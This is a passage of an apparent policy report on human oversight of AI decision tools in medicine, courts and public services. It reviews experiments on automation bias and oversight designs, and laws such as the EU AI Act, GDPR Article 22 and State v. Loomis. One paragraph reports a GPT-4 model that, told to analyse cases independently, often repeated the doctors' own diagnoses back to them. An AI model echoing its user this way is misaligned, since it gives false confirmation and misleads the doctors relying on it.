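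A gentler form of cognitive forcing gives people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts, and partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Cognitive forcing doesn't always work for harder judgments. In an experiment mentioned in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing features failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced.

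Public agencies often show staff an AI tool's answer before they make their own judgment. Prison officials in Catalonia see a risk rating from a system called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it, disagreeing with it 3.2% of the time. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this sequence in an experiment with 150 Spanish volunteers. Each volunteer read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the volunteers saw the AI's assessment first, and half gave their own judgment first.

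In the third case, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong advice lost most of their advantage once they saw it. Before seeing it, 66% of them gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the advice. Once they had seen it and could confirm or change their rating, only 43% were right. The figure for the other group at the same step was 34%, and chance could explain the difference.

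In the two cases where the AI's advice was right, 63% of the volunteers who had seen the advice rated both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. Someone who decides first and then refuses to change their answer would lose that help.

The order in which the AI and the user give their opinions seems to matter less when the users are doctors and the model is strong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases. They scored 85% on average if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors who gave their own opinion first had scored 75% before consulting the AI.

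The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient most directly. Deciding first may therefore have reduced the benefit doctors got from good advice. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether deciding first protected doctors from bad advice. Among doctors who decided first, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

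The model in the trial was also more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses when it received them with the case. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor would naturally take that agreement as confirmation. Software could prevent this by getting the model's answer before passing on the doctor's.

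Deciding first took doctors 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when doctors who didn't follow the instructions were left out. At that rate, a doctor who did this for 20 patients a day would spend about an extra half hour. The added step put few doctors off the tool, since at least 95% of each group said they would use it in their daily work. But these doctors had volunteered for a study of AI and had an hour set aside for it.

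Germany's breast-screening programme and the child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, have both used this order, but neither study compared it with the reverse.

### Training

It is hard to say what training achieves, because neither of Qazi's trials had an untrained group for comparison. The second trial does show that training leaves room for improvement, since the warnings raised scores among people with at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a model's answers.

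*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes signs that language models help doctors more when combined with AI training or a collaborative way of working. These causes are hard to separate by comparing trials. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 gave doctors no significant benefit, and they credit their collaborative design for the better result. But 32% of the doctors in the older trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the new one, so prior experience with AI could explain part of the improvement.

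Training can change how people use a tool, as it did for the Pakistani judges who took the JudgeGPT course. Feedback on real cases is probably more useful than a lecture on AI's limits, because it shows people which warnings they were wrong to dismiss. The coaching in Nairobi's clinics included this kind of feedback.

Medical schools are starting to combine lectures about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. A proper test of such a course would assign students to it at random and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong AI advice.

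### Dividing the work

All the designs above leave a person to judge each piece of advice. An alternative is to decide in advance which tasks go to AI and which to people. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher, and the physician Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

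One proposal describes three ways to divide work between radiologists and AI. In the first, AI prepares the background from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first, then AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, a clinic allocates cases so that AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and the rest get both. The proposal calls for pilot programmes to test these arrangements.

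The usual rule for allocating cases is to group them by the AI's score and estimate how many errors each option would produce in each group. The clinic multiplies those errors by their costs, adds the cost of staff time and picks the option with the lowest total cost. Suppose a missed disease costs 20 units, a false alarm costs 1 and a radiologist's reading costs 0.1. The AI gives 800 scans a low score and 200 an unclear one. Two patients in the low-score group and 40 in the unclear group are ill.

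| | 800 low-score scans | 200 unclear scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 missed, 0 false alarms: cost 40 | 12 missed, 40 false alarms: cost 280 |
| Radiologist alone | 1 missed, 20 false alarms: cost 120 | 8 missed, 30 false alarms: cost 210 |
| Radiologist with AI | 1 missed, 10 false alarms: cost 110 | 9 missed, 40 false alarms: cost 240 |

The cheapest plan lets AI clear the low-score scans and sends the unclear ones to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's result. It costs 250 units, compared with 320 if AI handles everything and 330 if a radiologist does. Compared with using only radiologists, it avoids 20 false alarms and 800 readings but misses one more patient. So this design can also trade one error for another, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a miss cost more than 90 units, the low-score scans should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's result.

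In the example, a radiologist does worse with AI than alone on the unclear scans because the figures are based on a pattern that Agarwal and colleagues estimated from their chest X-ray experiment.

The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening tested a cautious form of allocation. It used AI to set how many radiologists would read each scan, and a person still read every one. Other programmes have replaced one of the two readers with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, this halved the number of independent readings and found about as many cancers, but sent 38% more cases to arbitration, where readers settle disagreements. The extra arbitration takes up some of the time saved on readings.

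The same study's experiment gives some reassurance about over-trust. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Yet final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because at the chosen cutoff the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women. A second reader also can't correct every error. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that in eye screening, arbitration corrects an AI's error only if the human readers don't make the same one.

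Allocation removes the need to decide how far to trust the AI on each scan, but somebody still has to trust the cutoff. No reader sees the scans that score below it, so if the cutoff is too high, the clinic won't learn of the patients it missed until they fall ill. In the example, a clinic that randomly rechecked 5% of the low-score scans would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two missed patients. It would have to collect checks over many months or look for later diagnoses among the people it had cleared.

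Staff may also divide the work in ways that nobody planned. Some German radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for scans tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues learned that one reason was that the AI viewer and the other software didn't display each other's annotations properly, which made joint discussions awkward. These radiologists therefore read the scans most likely to need discussion without AI, for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

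The rule is much harder to apply to bail or child protection, because the selective labels problem would leave parts of the table blank.

### Which designs have the best evidence

Dividing the work between AI and people has the strongest support, mainly because of MASAI, a large randomised trial in a public screening programme. The trial supports only a division in which a radiologist still reads every scan. The evidence for letting AI clear cases alone is weaker, since the radiology estimates come from an experiment and a calculation.

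Case-by-case warnings come second because one randomised trial with physicians supports them. Having people decide before they see the AI's advice comes third. More experiments have tested it, but its benefit shrank or vanished in several of them, and with a good model it may lead people to ignore correct advice. Explanations come fourth because their effect depends on the format, and the best study can't fully separate that effect from the effect of a more accurate answer. Training comes next. It has changed how people use a tool but has not been shown to help them catch its mistakes. Stated uncertainty is last because the admissions experiment never showed officers any.

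| Design | Less wrong advice followed? | Right advice lost? | Test in a public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Not measured case by case | Not measured case by case | Yes, in Swedish breast screening |
| Case-by-case warnings | Probably | Unknown | No |
| Deciding first | Sometimes | Possibly | In use, but not compared with the reverse order |
| Explanations | Depends on the format | Step-by-step reasoning may increase its use | No |
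| Training | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, in Pakistan's courts, for how judges used the tool |
| Stated uncertainty | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Discussion in teams doesn't fit in this ranking, because the Colorado child-protection trials didn't test it separately from the score.

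## Rules that require human oversight

Few laws require agencies to use any of the designs just described. Most rules on human oversight require only that a person can check the software and overrule it. Some also require that person to be competent or to know about automation bias. None of the main rules explicitly requires an agency to show that its staff catch a tool's mistakes. The rules also cover staff who ignore good advice far less than staff who accept bad advice.

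### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, courts and public benefits, and medical software that needs outside approval before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it during use, understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

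Article 26 requires the hospital or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The hospital or agency must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case or a share of errors that an overseer should catch.

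The rule for some facial-recognition systems is stricter. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border officers. The second check may add little, because both people would be comparing photographs that the software selected for their similarity.

No agency has to comply with Article 14 or 26 yet. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer without changing the wording of either article. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives three dates:

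- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin

The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay partly to late technical standards, which would set out how companies can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management.

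The same amendment weakened the Act's training rule. Employers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. It is hard to say how much protection this removes, because nobody has shown that training helps people catch a tool's mistakes.

The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the supplier. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this neglects causes such as the work setting, which the agency controls. They want the technical standards to draw on research into automation bias and to hold both the supplier and the agency responsible. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the tissue-sample experiment described earlier, the volunteers with the most accurate idea of the AI's error rate followed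 its errors most.

The Act also doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, which averaged people's income and did great harm.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

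In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The company argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

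The case involved a private loan, but Article 22 also binds benefit offices and public hospitals. To apply the ruling, a court must determine how heavily an agency relies on a score, and how often the agency's decisions match the score doesn't show this. The bail judge in Dane County matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of hearings without seeing it. A comparison with similar cases that staff decided without the score would be better evidence, but few agencies have one.

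### Wisconsin's warnings about risk scores

In the American case *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individual sentence.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

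- the company keeps the method secret
- the scores describe groups, so they can't identify a particular high-risk individual
- some studies suggest that the tool may be biased in how it classifies minority offenders
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin
- its developers didn't design it for sentencing

These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't help a judge decide which scores to doubt, or how much. A judge who reads that a tool may be biased still can't tell whether a score of 8 out of 10 should have been a 7 or a 4.

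The duty to give independent reasons is also easy to satisfy. A judge who adds a year to a sentence because of the score can cite the defendant's criminal record, which helped to produce the score. One member of the court wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Nobody could tell from a written judgment which the judge had done, and the judge may not know either.

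No study seems to have tested whether the warnings changed any sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The warnings may not even improve judges' decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city where most judges' overrides made outcomes worse, a further warning against the tool could have done harm.

### American federal rules and medical software

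The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A tool is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to add safeguards for these tools, including testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum can cover diagnostic AI in a veterans' hospital, but it doesn't bind the state courts and county agencies that use most of the risk scores in this report.

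Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption.

The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer a list of options. Since revising its guidance in January 2026, it generally accepts a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That change may do little harm in itself. Radiologists in the experiment that presented GPT-4's answers in different formats accepted wrong answers more often from a ranked list than from a single diagnosis, though few of the answers were wrong.

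The condition about independent review is more worrying, because doctors who can check the reasoning may not. In the same experiment, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was flawed as when it was sound. The FDA is now considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*), but much of the AI used in healthcare falls outside its authority.

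### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An agency answers a questionnaire about each system, and the weighted answers place the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the required safeguards. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive also requires explanations and information about how to challenge a decision, and it requires outside peer review for systems at all but the lowest level.

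The directive matches safeguards to the stakes better than a single rule would. Much still depends on the official who has the final say, and the directive doesn't require proof that this official improves the decision.

Publishing an assessment of an AI tool doesn't necessarily help the people it affects. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the government's published assessment of a tool that sorts visitor-visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants were still comparing their cases with other people's to work out how officials reached decisions. Reddit users aren't typical of all applicants, and some may have blamed software for an officer's choice. But applicants who have to guess why they were refused will struggle to point out a mistake in the reasoning.

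### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the re-arrest experiment with Chen, reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools. If critics call a tool inaccurate or biased, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the supplier can then blame that person if the decision goes wrong.

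A wrongful-death case in Alabama involved software that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence and decide whether to approve the algorithm. If the agency couldn't show that its staff were able to check the output, it couldn't rely on their presence to justify using the algorithm.

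One reply is that people do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as justifying a decision and respecting the dignity of the person affected. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear their case even if a machine would predict re-arrest more accurately. This is a good reason to keep the judge, but it doesn't answer Green's point that the judge's presence is no evidence that the tool is safe.

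A stronger reply is that waiting for proof also harms people, and that officials working without AI never had to provide such proof. In the larger Colorado child-protection trial, children had about 34 fewer hospital admissions for injury per 1,000 when teams had a risk score. If that effect is real, delaying the score for 3,000 similar children would lead to about 100 more admissions.

Agencies may also be unable to get the proof without using the tool. The Colorado benefit appeared only in hospital records, so nobody could have found it in a laboratory or by counting how often the teams followed the score. Green's test is therefore workable only if agencies can run limited trials before full adoption.

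### What the child-protection results say about it

The child-protection results count against Green's claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms, at least as a general rule. The Colorado teams were free to ignore the score, and children seem to have done better when the teams had it. In Allegheny County, hotline workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, although they also investigated most of those whose scores were wrongly high.

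These workers had the caller's account, which their tools didn't use, and could look up the family's records. The Dutch officials who reviewed flagged benefit claims got no reason for a high score, so they had little to check it against. Both groups would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision. People's ability to oversee a tool seems to depend heavily on having information the tool lacks and the power to act on it.

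The results don't contradict Green's claim about legitimacy, because no trial tested whether oversight rules make governments more willing to buy bad tools. The Colorado county came close to what he recommends by randomly assigning the score and measuring what happened to children. His case for testing is stronger than his claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

### Rules for the organisation around the person

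Some proposals would change what happens before or after a person decides. The table separates what the main rules require from what researchers have measured.

| Design | Do the main rules require it? | Has anyone measured its effect on decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for overrides | No | Not separately |
| Telling staff about outcomes | They require monitoring, but not feedback to each worker | Only alongside other changes, in private clinics |
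| Planted errors | No | Not as a routine check on staff using decision support |
| Independent audit | Canada requires peer review for most levels | No |
| Enough time for review | No set amount | In a laboratory, with pathologists |
| Appeal | Often | Not its effect on how staff use a tool |
| Liability | It depends on the country and the case | Only in experiments |

Asking staff to explain their overrides would help an agency find out why they reject a tool's advice. But if following the tool needs no explanation, the form also gives staff a reason to give in. Take the judge in the earlier example, for whom a needless detention costs 1 unit and a release that leads to a crime costs 4. If an override form costs the judge *k* units of trouble, the judge will release someone against the tool's advice only when that person's risk is at or below

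(1 − *k*) / 5.

Without the form, the cut-off for detention is 20%. With a form that adds a burden of 0.25 units, it falls to 15%, so the judge detains someone with a 17% risk to avoid the paperwork. An agency could prevent this by asking for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not the judge followed the tool. The judge would then be equally likely to have to fill in the form either way, and the cut-off would stay at 20%.

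Nobody seems to have tested such a form on its own. The closest evidence is the experiment in which radiologists recommended slightly more needless follow-ups when they expected the AI's results to stay on file.

The evidence is stronger for telling staff how their cases turned out. Penda's clinics in Nairobi included feedback in their coaching, and officers with the tool made fewer errors afterwards, though the feedback may be only part of the reason.

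Feedback on single cases could mislead a bail judge, because courts can observe only how released defendants behave, not how detained ones would have behaved (the selective labels problem). The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city already overreacted to news of a serious violent arrest. A court would do better to report results over hundreds of cases, comparing judges with similar release rates.

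### Testing staff with planted errors

Airports test security staff by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A cancer screening programme could test radiologists in a similar way by occasionally showing them an old scan with a known cancer and a false "normal" label, and telling them afterwards. This would be the most direct way to measure over-trust, because the agency would know which advice was wrong.

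The method suits work in which real errors are rare. A radiologist who read only the low-scoring scans in Sweden's MASAI trial would find a cancer about once every 100 hours. If one scan in 500 were a test, the radiologist would see a test about every 10 hours.

A programme would need many tests to judge one person. If a radiologist accepts 6 of 20 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 52%. If they accept 60 of 200, the range is 24% to 37%. The tests should also include correct advice that looks doubtful, or staff could pass by rejecting anything unusual. The programme would also have to keep false results out of real patients' records.

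### Audits and time

An audit of a tool's accuracy can't show how staff use the tool. To find over-trust and under-trust, an auditor would need records of the tool's advice, the person's decision and, where possible, the outcome. Outside auditors often can't get these records. Spain's interior ministry, for example, refused to release the VioGén scores of all the women killed after an assessment.

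A legal duty to audit may also produce few audits. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, so the low number doesn't show how many broke it. For the same reason, a public agency shouldn't be able to exempt itself from an audit rule.

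Review time is easier to check before an agency buys a tool. If software will flag 100 cases a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the agency needs 25 hours of review time a day. If it pays for only one eight-hour shift, each case gets less than five minutes, however competent the reviewer is. Rosbach and colleagues found that when AI misled pathologists, time pressure made their errors larger but not more frequent. Nobody seems to have randomly varied review time in a working public service, though such a trial would be fairly simple.

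### Appeals

An appeal can bring in facts that neither the tool nor the official had. But appeals mostly correct errors that the people affected know about and can contest, such as a mistaken debt or a wrongly refused visa. A child whose case an agency wrongly dropped is unlikely to appeal, and a patient may never learn that a doctor dismissed a correct warning.

Appeals also correct few errors if each one affects only the person who brought it. If an agency sends 1,000 people incorrect debt notices, 5% appeal and 80% of those win, it will cancel 40 debts and keep demanding the other 960. Robodebt's appeals had this weakness. A rule that made an agency look for the same mistake in other cases would correct many more errors than a right of appeal alone.

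### Who pays when the advice is wrong

In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies calling for AI to remain an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. In October it published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, which can shift the cost of a claim from one party to another.

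The AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposals, a hospital, insurer or supplier that requires a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result from its use.

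The last proposal makes sense because a doctor who must use a tool may have little power to avoid its mistakes. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than suppliers, health systems or regulators. Making the organisation pay would give it a reason to test a tool before requiring staff to use it.

The protection for physicians is riskier. If it covered doctors who followed a tool but not those who overrode it, it would encourage over-trust. Suppose an AI tool classifies a scan as normal, but the radiologist suspects a bleed. Most radiologists would still care about the patient, but they would lose a legal reason to order another scan, because anyone who accepted the tool's result couldn't be held liable, however strong their suspicion was. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by withdrawing the protection from doctors who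 had good reason to doubt the advice.

Developers would respond to liability too. A company that pays for missed cancers but not for needless biopsies has a reason to make its software flag more scans. Radiologists would then see more false alarms and might start to ignore correct alerts as well.

The proposal to disclose performance data has the most direct experimental support. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who had overruled AI less harshly when they knew the AI's error rate. If real juries reacted the same way, doctors would have less to fear from rejecting advice they believed was wrong. No study has yet shown that changing liability law makes doctors better at deciding when to follow AI.
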